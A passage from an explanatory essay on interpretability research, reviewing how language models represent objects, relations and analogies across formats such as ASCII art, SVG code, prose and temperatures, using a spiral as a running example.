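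Both of these scores are defined by matching words, so they would also miss part of what Tarng and colleagues found. In an ASCII face, the "eyes" feature activates on @ signs, which would lower its input score even though it responds to eyes. Features like this, which respond to a meaning in whatever form it appears, may partly explain the low scores in the middle layers.

### What this would predict for a spiral

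The strongest evidence in the Anthropic study is that one feature recurs across ASCII art, SVG code and prose, and that "say smile" both recurs and changes what the model draws. There is less evidence on near misses. A stray @ sign is one, but the study does not report how often the "eyes" feature was active on wheels, buttons or other small circles where an eye would be plausible, or how many concepts the researchers tried without success. Anthropic asks readers to treat the findings like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

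Even after the labels are removed from a drawing, a model can still use what it learned from labelled drawings elsewhere. *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) points out that code for pictures on the web contains comments and names that reveal what it depicts. A model could learn from these that two small circles inside a large one usually go with the word "eyes". That would be a real connection between code and word, but it might hold only for common ways of drawing familiar things.

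The study makes it plausible that a model with a feature for spirals in prose would activate the same feature on unlabelled SVG code for a spiral. The feature should become active only after the model has read enough of the curve, because the points (1,0) and (0,2) could begin many shapes and only later points make it clear that the distance from the origin is growing. Earlier shapes that suggest a snail would probably help the model recognise the spiral, as the outline of a head helps it recognise eyes. They could also mislead the model, so that concentric rings on a snail's back activate the spiral feature much as the collar activated the mouth feature.

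The study gives much less reason to expect the feature to be active on a bare list of coordinates. Eyes are the same kind of object in a drawing and in prose, and the model can identify them by their position among other parts of a face. A lone spiral has no such surroundings, so the model would have to compare the distances of successive points from the centre. There is even less reason to expect the feature to be active on the story of a wage-price spiral, which contains no drawn object. Tarng and colleagues focused on concrete things and leave open whether similar features exist for more abstract properties such as artistic style. They also did not investigate how the model gets from characters or coordinates to the feature, so the study cannot show whether the model computes anything like distance from a centre.

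Failure to find a spiral feature would also be inconclusive. *Steering LLMs?* notes that an SAE's dictionary is not guaranteed to contain every feature, so a model might represent spirals in a way that a particular SAE misses.

### How well models name and draw such pictures

A model can have features for eyes and mouths and still fail to name a whole drawing. *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,135 pieces of ASCII art and asked models to choose the right label from four. Given the drawings as text, GPT-4o was right 76% of the time, GPT-5-mini 61% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60%. Given them as images, each model scored 76% or 77%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

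Such scores depend heavily on which wrong answers are offered. For *ASCIIEval*, an older benchmark, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) took the wrong options from the same group as the right one, so the wrong options for an animal were other animals. They also removed any words from the drawings. With text input and each class counted equally, GPT-4o scored 80% on ASCIIBench but 43% on ASCIIEval. In a 2025 update of ASCIIEval, GPT-5 reached 56% from text and 88% from images, while people averaged 98%.

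Models given text did better on short drawings, where a few neighbouring characters can be distinctive, and models given images did better on large ones. Jia and colleagues suspect that tokens are the main obstacle. A model's tokens join characters along a line, so characters that sit one above the other can be far apart in the input. This would make an ASCII spiral harder to recognise, because its strokes connect across lines. All the models also struggled with symbols, although they did well on famous logos. They did badly on astrological signs, which are perhaps the closest thing in the benchmark to abstract figures, but the benchmark contains only 11 of them.

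Models score much lower when they have no options to choose from. In *Unlocking the Latent Canvas*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models what each of 200 text drawings depicted. Gemini 3.0 Flash named 30.5% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 15% and GPT-5.2 14%. Tarng and colleagues found their body-part features in the base version of Sonnet 4.5, so a model can evidently have such features and still name drawings poorly. A model might detect an eye without working out which animal it belongs to, and many of these drawings were harder to recognise than a smiley face.

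The models ranked differently at drawing than at naming. Zheng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro grade ASCII art that the models drew for new requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.722, GPT-5.2 0.650 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, the best at naming, 0.505. Gemini 3 Pro also generated much of the accompanying training set and judged the naming answers, which might have favoured Gemini 3.0 Flash on the naming task.

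Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on their own drawings. It named 14% of the test drawings when trained only to name them and 20% when trained to both name and draw, a difference of 12 drawings out of 200. They conclude that learning to draw improves recognition. The evidence is modest, since the gain was only one percentage point when the model chose from a list. The model trained on both tasks did far better on categories it had seen in training (29%) than on new ones (11%), so much of its skill did not carry over to unfamiliar subjects.

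By early 2024, models that had only received text could draw by writing code. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write programs that drew shapes, objects and scenes, including a birthday cake in the shape of a car. The models had particular trouble with concepts that combined several shapes in a specific arrangement, but their drawings still contained useful visual information. Classifying photographs with an image network trained only on language models' drawings gave 36% accuracy, compared with 4% for an untrained network and 56% for one trained on real photographs.

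The models were much weaker at recognition. Sharma and colleagues gave them people's drawings as code and asked them to choose among five labels, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4 was right for 23% of objects and 21% of scenes, while GPT-3.5 did better on scenes, at 38%. The drawings that the models failed to recognise tended to show their subject in an unusual way, which fits the idea that the models had learned common ways of drawing things.

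Newer models have improved at both tasks. *VectorGym* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on SVG files from real software projects. GPT-5.1 scored 93 out of 100 for drawing from a description and 62 for describing a picture from its code, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 90 and 70. The two tasks used different grading criteria, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Describing also requires more inference, because a request for a drawing names the objects, while the code may give only shapes, colours and coordinates.

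## The same relation in different formats

The "eyes" feature responds to one kind of object drawn in several ways. To recognise a spiral in different forms, a model would have to represent the relation between successive points that those forms share. Researchers have studied relations mostly through pairs of words. For example, hot–cold and big–small are both pairs of opposites, and a model can complete such a pair in English or French, by writing the missing word or choosing it from a list. Models have internal codes that represent the same relation across these formats, but the parts of a model that hold such a code are often not the parts that contribute most to its answer.

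### Two ways to rank attention heads

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations: opposites, synonyms, categories (apple, fruit), causes (rain, wet), translation, past tense and plural. They tested each relation in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each open-ended prompt gave five complete pairs and then a word without its partner. Each multiple-choice prompt gave three answered questions and then an unanswered one, all with four options. The prompts never named the relation, so the model had to infer it from the examples. The researchers ran 1,050 prompts, 50 for each relation in each format, on four models: a small and a large version each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

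They looked for the relations in the outputs of attention heads and ranked the heads in two ways. One ranking uses activation patching to measure a head's effect on the answer. The researchers take a prompt such as "hot–cold, big–small, clean–?" and spoil it, for instance as "house–cold, eagle–small, clean–?". The examples no longer show opposites, so the model has little reason to answer "dirty". The researchers then replace one head's output with that head's average output on intact prompts for opposites, and see how much more likely "dirty" becomes. The difference is the head's causal indirect effect:

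CIE(a) = P(y | p̃, a := ā) − P(y | p̃)

Here p̃ is the spoiled prompt, y is the right answer, and ā is the average output that replaces the output of head a. If the probability of "dirty" rises from 5% to 20%, the effect is 0.15. Opiełka and colleagues averaged the effect over all the relations and formats, took the few heads with the largest effects, and added up their outputs. The sum is called a function vector, a concept Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024.

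The other ranking uses representational similarity analysis (RSA) and ignores the answer altogether. For every pair of prompts i and j, the researchers compute the cosine similarity of the head's two outputs, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They compare these similarities with a table of ones and zeros:

RSA(a) = ρ(cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), dᵢⱼ), over all pairs of prompts

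where vᵢ is the head's output on prompt i, dᵢⱼ is 1 if the two prompts share a relation and 0 if they don't, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. The 1,050 prompts form 550,725 pairs. A smaller case shows how the score works. Take four prompts, one each for opposites and synonyms in open-ended and multiple-choice form. They form six pairs, and two of these share a relation. A head whose outputs are alike for exactly those two pairs scores 1. A head that groups the prompts by format instead scores −0.5. Adding up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector, which the same three researchers had introduced a year earlier in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025).

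RSA therefore checks whether the state recurs when the surface changes and whether it is absent for near misses, such as synonyms when the relation is "opposite of". These are two of the three working tests of representation. The causal indirect effect covers the third, whether changing the state changes behaviour. A head can rank high on one measure and low on the other.

### Different heads for the relation and the answer

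In all four models, the five heads with the largest causal effects and the five with the highest RSA scores did not overlap. The top 20 on each list shared between zero and four heads, depending on the model, although both kinds of head tended to lie in similar layers. The separation is less strict further down the lists. In the larger Llama model, the top hundred on each list shared six heads, while two random lists of that length, drawn from the model's 5,120 heads, would share about two.

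In the larger Llama model, function vectors for different relations were nearly identical when the question type was the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors grouped by relation, though they kept some trace of the format.

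Function vectors still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues used multiple-choice prompts that asked for the word itself, as open-ended prompts do, instead of a letter. The difference in answer type therefore does not fully explain the grouping. They also tested whether patching within a single format had favoured heads specific to that format. To do this, they took a head's output from one format and inserted it into a spoiled prompt in another. The five most effective heads always included one to four of the original function-vector heads, and never any of the top concept-vector heads.

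This last experiment also complicates the claim that function vectors have no common code. Outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right open-ended English answer by as much as 0.23, even though the vectors from the two formats were almost at right angles. A small shared part could explain both results. If each vector consisted of a large format-specific part and a common part 30% as long, their cosine similarity would be only about 0.08, but the common part could still affect the answer. Opiełka and colleagues conclude from the low similarity that the function vectors contain no relation code that a simple linear method could read across formats, but it seems safer to say that any such code is small compared with the information about format.

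### What each vector does to "salty"

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed two relations. One prompt interleaved three pairs of English opposites with two translations from English to French, and ended with the word "salty". Without steering, the larger Llama model gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then steered the model by adding a vector for opposites to its activation at the last position. The table shows which next tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, depending on which prompts the vector came from.

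| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts promoted "su" and "dou", which begin *sucré* and *doux*, two French words for "sweet", so it contained both the relation and the language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly promoted the bracket that comes before an answer's letter. The concept vector promoted "sweet" whichever format it came from.

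More generally, function vectors usually had the larger effect when their source matched the format of the new prompt, but they often lost this advantage when the format changed. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less. In another test, the prompts mixed Spanish opposites with translations into English and ended with *vivo* ("alive"). A concept vector from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish opposite, *muerto*. The vector seems to encode "give the opposite" without specifying the language, which the rest of the prompt determines.

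Steering shows that a model can use a vector, but not that it normally does. The best results came from adding the vectors at 10 or 15 times their ordinary size. Concept vectors could strengthen a relation already in the prompt but could not introduce one. They had almost no effect on a prompt with no examples, and they did not restore the right answer when the examples were corrupted.

A model can therefore represent an abstract relation in parts that contribute little to its answer. If the drawing, the list of points and the woman in the tower all produced a common internal state, that state would not by itself explain how the model finds the next point, because the model might continue the list by a method that works only on lists of numbers. If removing the common state left the answer unchanged, the model might still have a general code for spirals.

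### How little the concept heads do

Patching one head into a spoiled prompt is a demanding test, because that head has to restore the answer almost alone. Removing heads from an intact prompt gives a milder result. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed heads in 17 models, using sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", whose next item is "risk". This sequence follows AAABAAAB, one of eight abstract patterns in the study. These patterns are closer to a spiral than word pairs are, because the rule governs a whole series. The researchers identified the concept heads by RSA across English words, German words and symbols, and across open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

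They then set more and more heads to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads. Averaged across the models, removing the function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random ones. For the concept heads, the largest difference was 20.7 points, so they matter too, but less. Some of their effect may come from heads that are on both lists, since this difference peaked only after the researchers had removed about a fifth of all heads, and two lists of that length must overlap a good deal.

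The same study has a clearer case of a model that keeps a pattern but uses it less well. In the larger Llama model, Pinier and colleagues removed 130 heads that attend mainly to repeated items, and accuracy fell by 5.5 points. But a classifier that read the outputs of later concept heads still identified the pattern every time, so the drop was not caused by those heads losing information about the pattern.

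Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations for the division between concept heads and function-vector heads. Concept heads may detect the relation and function-vector heads apply it, similar to the distinction Tarng and colleagues make between perceptual and motor features. Or the concept heads may be a parallel backup that matters mainly when other parts fail. Nobody has yet traced whether the concept heads pass anything to the function-vector heads, which would help decide between these explanations.

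### Codes that are both shared and causal

Other work supports the idea that function vectors depend on how a task is posed. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from solved examples and from written instructions, such as an instruction to map a country to its capital. Of the 20 most effective attention heads for each format, only 7 were the same in Llama 3.2 3B and only 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which could mean that they carry different information, although in some cases adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

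Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, found more sharing in Claude Haiku 3.5. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for "opposite" became active in all three languages, alongside separate features for the word's meaning and for the language of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features and added "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question, so features that do not depend on the language also determine the answer.

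This sharing has limits. Of the 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential on all three. The replacement features had to be about four times as strong as in their original prompt before the answer changed. English also appeared to be the default output language.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lindsey and colleagues changed the language but kept the question open-ended. When Opiełka and colleagues patched between English and French open-ended prompts, they also found strong effects, and four of the five most effective heads were the usual function-vector heads. The main difference in their data was between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, which Lindsey and colleagues did not compare. The Claude prompts also asked explicitly for an opposite, while the Llama and Qwen models had to infer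 the relation from examples.

Vision-language models provide a second example of a representation shared between formats. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) used six simple tasks, such as naming an animal's young. They gave a model five text examples of a task, copied the activation of a whole layer just before an answer, and inserted it while the model processed a picture with no other instructions. The model Idefics2 then answered correctly 51% of the time, which was better than when it was given the text examples before the picture (18%) or picture examples (43%). The copied activation therefore carried the task from text to pictures.

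A whole layer's activation contains the contributions of many heads, including any that hold a concept vector or a function vector. It can therefore transfer well even if no single head is both abstract and influential. The tasks also all used the same question-and-answer layout, so they do not test the kind of format change that separated the function vectors.

### Matching relations between pictures

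All these tasks link one thing to another, such as an animal to its young. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) instead studies relations among objects within a picture, using a test from developmental psychology. The model sees two sample pictures that share a made-up name. One might show three blue circles and the other three red triangles, both running small, large, small. The model must then choose which of two new pictures has the same name. One shows green squares that run small, large, small. The other reuses the blue circles and red triangles but breaks the pattern. Young children tend to choose the familiar objects, while adults tend to choose the relation. Neither choice is strictly wrong, so the paper reports how often a model chooses the relation.

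GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it every time when they answered directly. GPT-5.4-mini chose it in 32% of trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43%, so both leaned towards the familiar objects. Asking them to reason step by step raised these rates to 83% and nearly 100%. InternVL3 14B chose it more often when each picture contained more objects, going from 10% with two objects to 83% with twenty, perhaps because a longer row makes the pattern stand out.

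The researchers then applied RSA to whole layers of models with downloadable weights. They measured how similar a layer's activations were for the four pictures in a trial, and compared the results with two ideal tables. In the relation table, the samples resemble the picture with the same relation, and in the object table, they resemble the picture with the same objects. In the 4B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5, early layers fitted the object table and later layers fitted the relation table, with the change about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model. In the 0.8B version, the object table fitted best at every depth, yet the model chose at chance instead of favouring the picture with the same objects, so even a strong internal grouping need not determine the choice.

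Minegishi and colleagues patched single attention heads in Gemma 4 26B to find parts that do determine the model's choice. A few heads accounted for most of the effect. When the three strongest relational heads were set to zero, the share of direct answers that were relational fell from 100% to 50%, which is chance. This looks like a counterexample to the division that Opiełka and colleagues found, since the heads that support the relational choice are clearly causal here.

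But the experiment selected these heads by their effect alone. The researchers swapped outputs between trials in which the relational match was image A and trials in which it was image B, so a head that carried only the letter of the chosen image would also have been selected. The strongest head was in one of the last layers, where a model would be expected to prepare its answer. Removing the three heads did more harm than removing three random ones on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the model must produce a coloured grid instead of a letter, which suggests that the heads carry more than the letter. But late heads may matter more than random ones on any task. Nobody tested whether these heads produce similar outputs for circles and squares in the same pattern, so it is unknown whether they represent the pattern abstractly as well as affect the answer.

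The agreement with Opiełka and colleagues is clearer when the model reasons in words. With the same three heads set to zero, Gemma 4 26B returned to 100% once it could reason step by step. It must have identified the relation without those heads, though the test covered only 60 judgements per condition. A single experiment like this can therefore show that part of the model matters for direct answers without showing that the model always needs it to identify the relation.

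### Finding a relation and applying it

Analogies offer another way to separate these steps. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, tested three models on incomplete statements such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only analogies for which the model gave both facts correctly when asked directly, so a wrong answer had to come from a failure on the analogy rather than a missing fact. They also dropped analogies the model could answer without the first pair.

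Lee and colleagues inserted activations from the middle of an analogy into a separate prompt that led the model to describe them in words. When the model had answered the analogy correctly, the activations at "Jane Austen" and "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers often yielded the relation, "author of". When it had answered wrongly, they yielded the relation much less often, although they still contained information about the people and books. This link between the relation and correct answers differs from the account in which an abstract code is separate from the answer. The methods may explain the difference, because Lee and colleagues read the full activation at a position, so the relation they decoded could come from the heads that drive the answer as well as from those that hold an abstract code.

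Their second finding fits the earlier picture better. They took analogies that a model had got wrong and replaced the first pair with one from an analogy it had got right. This corrected 32% to 38% of the errors, depending on the model. For the remaining errors, they copied the activation at the second item ("Jane Austen" in the example) into the position of the word "as", which links the two pairs. This corrected 26% to 38% of them. Many failures therefore occurred even with a first pair that had worked elsewhere, and moving information to the right position repaired some of them. The repair rates are for the best combination of layers tried, so they show what is possible more than what would work in general. People, by contrast, can usually apply a relation easily once they have found it.

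Lee and colleagues also used short stories. Each source story came with an analogous story that shared few words with it and a distractor that shared many. A simple probe on the outputs of individual attention heads in Qwen2.5 14B distinguished analogous pairs from distractor pairs with an average accuracy of 83% in layers 20 to 30. The model itself chose the analogous story in both orders of presentation for 197 of 360 items (55%). The two figures are not directly comparable, because guessing would give the probe 50% and the model 25%. Still, the model often chose the distractor even though its middle layers contained usable information about the analogy.

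To see how the model's correct choices differed from its wrong ones, Lee and colleagues matched the words of two stories by their activations. Two words count as a match if each is the other's nearest neighbour, and the alignment score is the number of matches divided by the number of tokens in the shorter story. In one pair, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model chose correctly, the source story aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor, especially in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the distractor usually aligned better. A drawn spiral and a wage-price spiral would need to share this kind of matched arrangement, but the evidence that alignment affects the model's choice is only correlational, because the researchers did not alter the alignment to see whether the choice would change.

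## The same structure in unrelated subjects

A model could link a drawn spiral to a wage-price spiral in two ways. It could have one direction in its activation space that is active for both, as the "eyes" feature is active for eyes in drawings and in prose. Or it could keep the two subjects in separate regions and arrange both regions in the same way. Five points on the drawing and five rounds of wage bargaining might then have no feature in common, but the similarities among the points would follow the same pattern as those among the rounds. For example, if the first point were closer to the second than to the fifth, the same would be true of the rounds. A researcher who looked only for a shared feature would miss this kind of link.

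The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman described such a match in 1970 and called it a second-order isomorphism. On their account, the internal representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. The match is second-order because it holds between the similarities among objects and the similarities among their representations. Edelman and Shahbazi (2012), in *Renewing the respect for similarity*, argue that a representation that individually resembles its object only postpones the problem of making sense of the world, because something would still have to recognise what the representation depicts.

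In people, such patterns of similarity can persist when words replace pictures. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's similarity judgements for captions closely match those for the pictures described. The caption judgements also predicted other people's brain responses to the pictures, even when the people judging the captions had not yet seen the pictures.

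Shepard and Chipman compared things in the world with states of a mind, but an analogy requires comparing two regions inside the same system.

### Water words and temperatures

*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model arranges words for states of water, such as "icy water" and "steam", in the same way as temperatures in degrees. The model is gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google with 26 layers.

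They first made a steering vector for each of 18 water words and each whole degree from −20 to 110 °C. They used the common method of taking the difference between two averages, with 72 short texts containing each concept, and scaled every vector to length 1. The texts for "snow" described everyday scenes, such as a bakery opening on a snowy morning, and gave no numerical temperatures. The texts for temperatures used sentences such as "The thermometer reads about −20 °C" and contained no water words.

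They then computed what they call moves, the differences between two vectors in the same subject:

m(x→y) = v(y) − v(x)

Subtracting the vector for "icy water" from the vector for "boiling water" removes whatever the two have in common, including much of what makes both about water, and leaves the move from one to the other. To find the matching move in degrees, Cowley and colleagues gave each water word a typical temperature, such as 1 °C for icy water, 10 °C for rain and 100 °C for boiling water. The move from "icy water" to "boiling water" then matches the move from 1 to 100 °C. They sorted the words into three scales (forms of water, kinds of precipitation, and water with an adjective) and took only moves from colder to warmer within a scale, which gave 49 moves.

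For every pair of moves within a subject, they computed a distance:

D(m, m′) = 1 − cos(m, m′)

This gives one table of 1,176 distances for water and another for degrees. In the water table, for example, the move from "icy water" to "boiling water" might be closer to the move from "cold water" to "hot water" than to the move from "cool water" to "warm water". The degrees table matches if the move from 1 to 100 °C is closer to the move from 8 to 55 °C than to the move from 15 to 35 °C. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the two tables match overall. It doesn't compare water vectors with degree vectors, so a high score is possible even if the two regions share no direction.

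The two tables would agree somewhat even if the words were paired at random. Two moves that start from the same word subtract the same vector, which makes them similar. If all the original vectors were at right angles, two moves with the same start would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and two moves with no word in common would have a similarity of 0. This pattern appears in both tables, whatever the words mean. Cowley and colleagues therefore shuffled the temperatures among the water words 5,000 times and recomputed the correlation each time.

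At layer 10, the real pairing gave a correlation of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 for the shuffled pairings. About half of the correlation therefore comes from the way the tables are built. The rest is unlikely to be due to chance, since 95% of the shuffles scored below 0.41. The result was the same in Fahrenheit, and the correlation was above the shuffled baseline at all nine layers tested.

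Matching moves had an average cosine similarity of 0.07, so the move from "icy water" to "boiling water" was almost at right angles to the move from 1 to 100 °C. Even within a subject, the moves were far from parallel, averaging 0.16 for water and 0.24 for Celsius. The model does not seem to have a single "warmer" direction for either subject.

The two subjects had little in common in an SAE with about 16,000 entries. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 strongest features. Five words for frozen water each shared one feature, labelled "seasonal weather and winter apparel", with their temperatures. On average, matching concepts overlapped only slightly more than mismatched ones. This doesn't rule out shared features below the top 20, and the difference between scenes and thermometer readings probably made the strongest features differ.

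A simpler explanation for the agreement is that both subjects run along a scale. The Celsius texts differed only in the number, so the layout of that region may reflect the size of numbers and have little to do with heat. Matching the water words with 18 weights or prices in the same order would test this. The problem would be worse for spirals, because points that wind outward, points that run outward in a straight line, and a series of rising wages all go from small to large. An experimenter would need to include the straight line as a control to show that the turning matters as well as the growth.

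### Metaphors and professions

Most analogies do not involve a measurable quantity such as temperature, so Cowley and colleagues also tested three metaphors that George Lakoff and Mark Johnson had described. In "argument is war", "attack" matches "criticise" and "surrender" matches "concede". In "ideas are food", "digest" matches "comprehend". In "importance is size", "tiny" matches "negligible" and "colossal" matches "momentous". The texts used to make the vectors contained only literal uses of each word, so "attack" always meant an armed assault and phrases such as "a half-baked idea" never appeared.

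They also compared five professions, each with the same six roles. These include doctor, patient and clinic in medicine, and lawyer, client and law firm in law. They repeated everything on two larger models, OLMo 3.1 32B and Qwen3 32B. The table shows how often the agreement exceeded the shuffled baseline at the usual 5% threshold.

| Comparison | Gemma 2 2B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
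| Water words and °C | 9 of 9 layers | 9 of 9 layers | 9 of 9 layers |
| Importance and size | 4 of 4 layers | 4 of 4 layers | 4 of 4 layers |
| Argument and war | 4 of 4 layers | 4 of 4 layers | 4 of 4 layers |
| Ideas and food | 4 of 4 layers | 2 of 4 layers | 3 of 4 layers |
| Pairs of professions | 2 of 10 pairs | 2 or 3 of 10 pairs, depending on layer | 2 of 10 pairs |

The result for ideas and food is fragile even in Gemma. One of the metaphor's twelve pairs is "swallow" and "accept", and at layer 10 at least one of the two vectors did not steer the model at all. Without that pair, the agreement at layer 10 was no longer significant. Cowley and colleagues attribute this to limited statistical power. But when they compared the metaphors with similar numbers of pairs left in each, agreement for argument and war was still well above the baseline, while agreement for ideas and food mostly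 was not, so the small sample cannot fully explain the loss of significance.

The professions show why the baseline matters. At layer 10 in Gemma, medicine and law had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for water and temperature. But matching the roles at random gave a correlation at least as high about 15% of the time, so 0.84 is weak evidence that the model matches doctors with lawyers and patients with clients. The only profession pairs that passed the comparison with random matching were medicine with dentistry and law with teaching.

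Cowley and colleagues suspect that the professions are too close together for this test, since a vector from one profession was almost as similar to vectors from another as to those from its own. However, they also found that the move from "doctor" to "patient" pointed partly the same way as the move from "lawyer" to "client", and for all ten pairs of professions the average similarity of matching moves was higher than in 95% of shuffles. The model may therefore link professions mainly through shared directions. If so, failing the layout test does not mean that it treats them as unrelated.

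Shared directions also play some part in the metaphors, so a model can apparently link two subjects in both ways at once. The cosine similarity of matching moves was low, between 0.07 and 0.25, but it was above the same shuffled threshold for every metaphor at every layer tested in Gemma. For importance and size at layer 10, it was 0.23, against a threshold of 0.12.

### Who chose the pairs

Cowley and colleagues decided in advance that dew belongs at 10 °C and that "chew" corresponds to "ponder", because trying every possible pairing would have taken too much computing. This invites an old objection to explanations based on matching structure, stated in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, that anyone patient enough can find some mapping between almost any two patterns. The shuffles answer much of this objection, since a pairing fixed beforehand had to beat thousands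 of random ones. They do not show that the chosen pairing is the best one, and the method cannot find an analogy that nobody has proposed.

The metaphors are also a fairly easy case. People attack positions and digest ideas in ordinary English, so a model could learn the link from words that appear in both subjects. Its vector for "attack" may partly encode argument even in a story about soldiers. The wage-price spiral has the same problem, because economists use the geometric word for it. The woman in the tower and the wage negotiators would make a better pair, as long as neither text contains "spiral".

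A matching layout also doesn't show that the model ever compares the two regions. Cowley and colleagues accept this and say that only evidence about the model's circuits could show that it uses the relation. *Second order isomorphism* makes a similar point about Shepard and Chipman's idea as applied to the brain. A match between relations is static, and the paper proposes giving the representations an active role, so that they can carry out analogies as well as mirror them.

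### Lining up one region with another

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced one case in which a model does compare two regions with a similar shape. They studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens and cannot see the page, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains and how long the earlier lines were. It represents each count along its own curve.

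An attention head then rotates one curve to line up with the other, so that a count of 42 characters, for example, lies beside a line width slightly above 42. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width of the text. Other heads do the same with different offsets, and together the heads give a finer estimate of the space left.

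Gurnee and colleagues also checked that the count affects the output. In a prompt where the current line had 42 characters, they replaced the part of the activation that held this count with the average for other counts, and this changed whether the model started a new line. So a model can use two regions with matching layouts. But both regions in this example hold numbers of characters, which are much more closely related than food and ideas.

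In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch to study how a network might learn to connect separate subjects. They invented two groups of ten entities and gave every ordered pair in the first group a relation label. The second group had different entities, but corresponding pairs had the same labels. The training data included these labelled pairs and most of the correspondences between the groups, marked by a special token, f. The model then had to supply a correspondence it had not seen, much as a physics student might work out which part of an atom corresponds to the sun by comparing what each does.

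The models learned in a fixed order. They first memorised the training facts, then learned to combine two facts into a new one, and only later learned to complete the analogies. Analogy learning was easy to disrupt. The models never learned analogies with only 100 relation labels, perhaps because too few labels leave many entities with similar roles. Strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also prevented analogy learning, although the models could still combine facts. Models with activations of 128 or 256 numbers learned analogies more often than those with 64 or 512. Deeper models also did worse until Minegishi and colleagues adjusted the learning rate. In the default set-up, with ten correspondences and a tenth of them held out, each run tested just one new correspondence, so small differences between settings may not be reliable.

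As a measure of alignment, Minegishi and colleagues added up the squared distances between counterparts:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the vector for entity i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. This sum fell substantially before the model began to complete analogies. The model then found an entity's counterpart by adding a single vector, the one for f:

counterpart ≈ entity + f

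If this held exactly, the second group would be a shifted copy of the first. For any two entities a and b, the difference between their counterparts would be (b + f) − (a + f) = b − a, so the differences in the two groups would be parallel. In Gemma, the differences between water words were nearly at right angles to those between the matching temperatures, so adding one vector cannot turn both "icy water" into 1 °C and "boiling water" into 100 °C. The model would need something more like the rotation in Claude, which changes directions as well as positions.

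Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same signs in pretrained models, including the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. They gave the models a prompt that set up two small groups with matching relations and asked for a missing counterpart. In the later layers, the counterparts' activations moved closer together as the logit lens showed the right answer becoming more likely. These links existed only within a prompt, while those between food and ideas would have to come from training, so a model may well handle the two differently. Most of this evidence is also correlational, because the researchers did not push the counterparts' activations apart to see whether the model would then fail.

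### Spiral-shaped representations of other things

Gurnee and colleagues' counting curve in activation space looks like a helix in three dimensions, which could easily mislead someone looking for spirals in a model. The curve represents how many characters a line contains, whatever the text is about. Shepard and Chipman's remark about the square also applies in reverse, so a representation shaped like a square or a spiral need not represent one.

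The clearest example is arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a model's activation for a number a is close to

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

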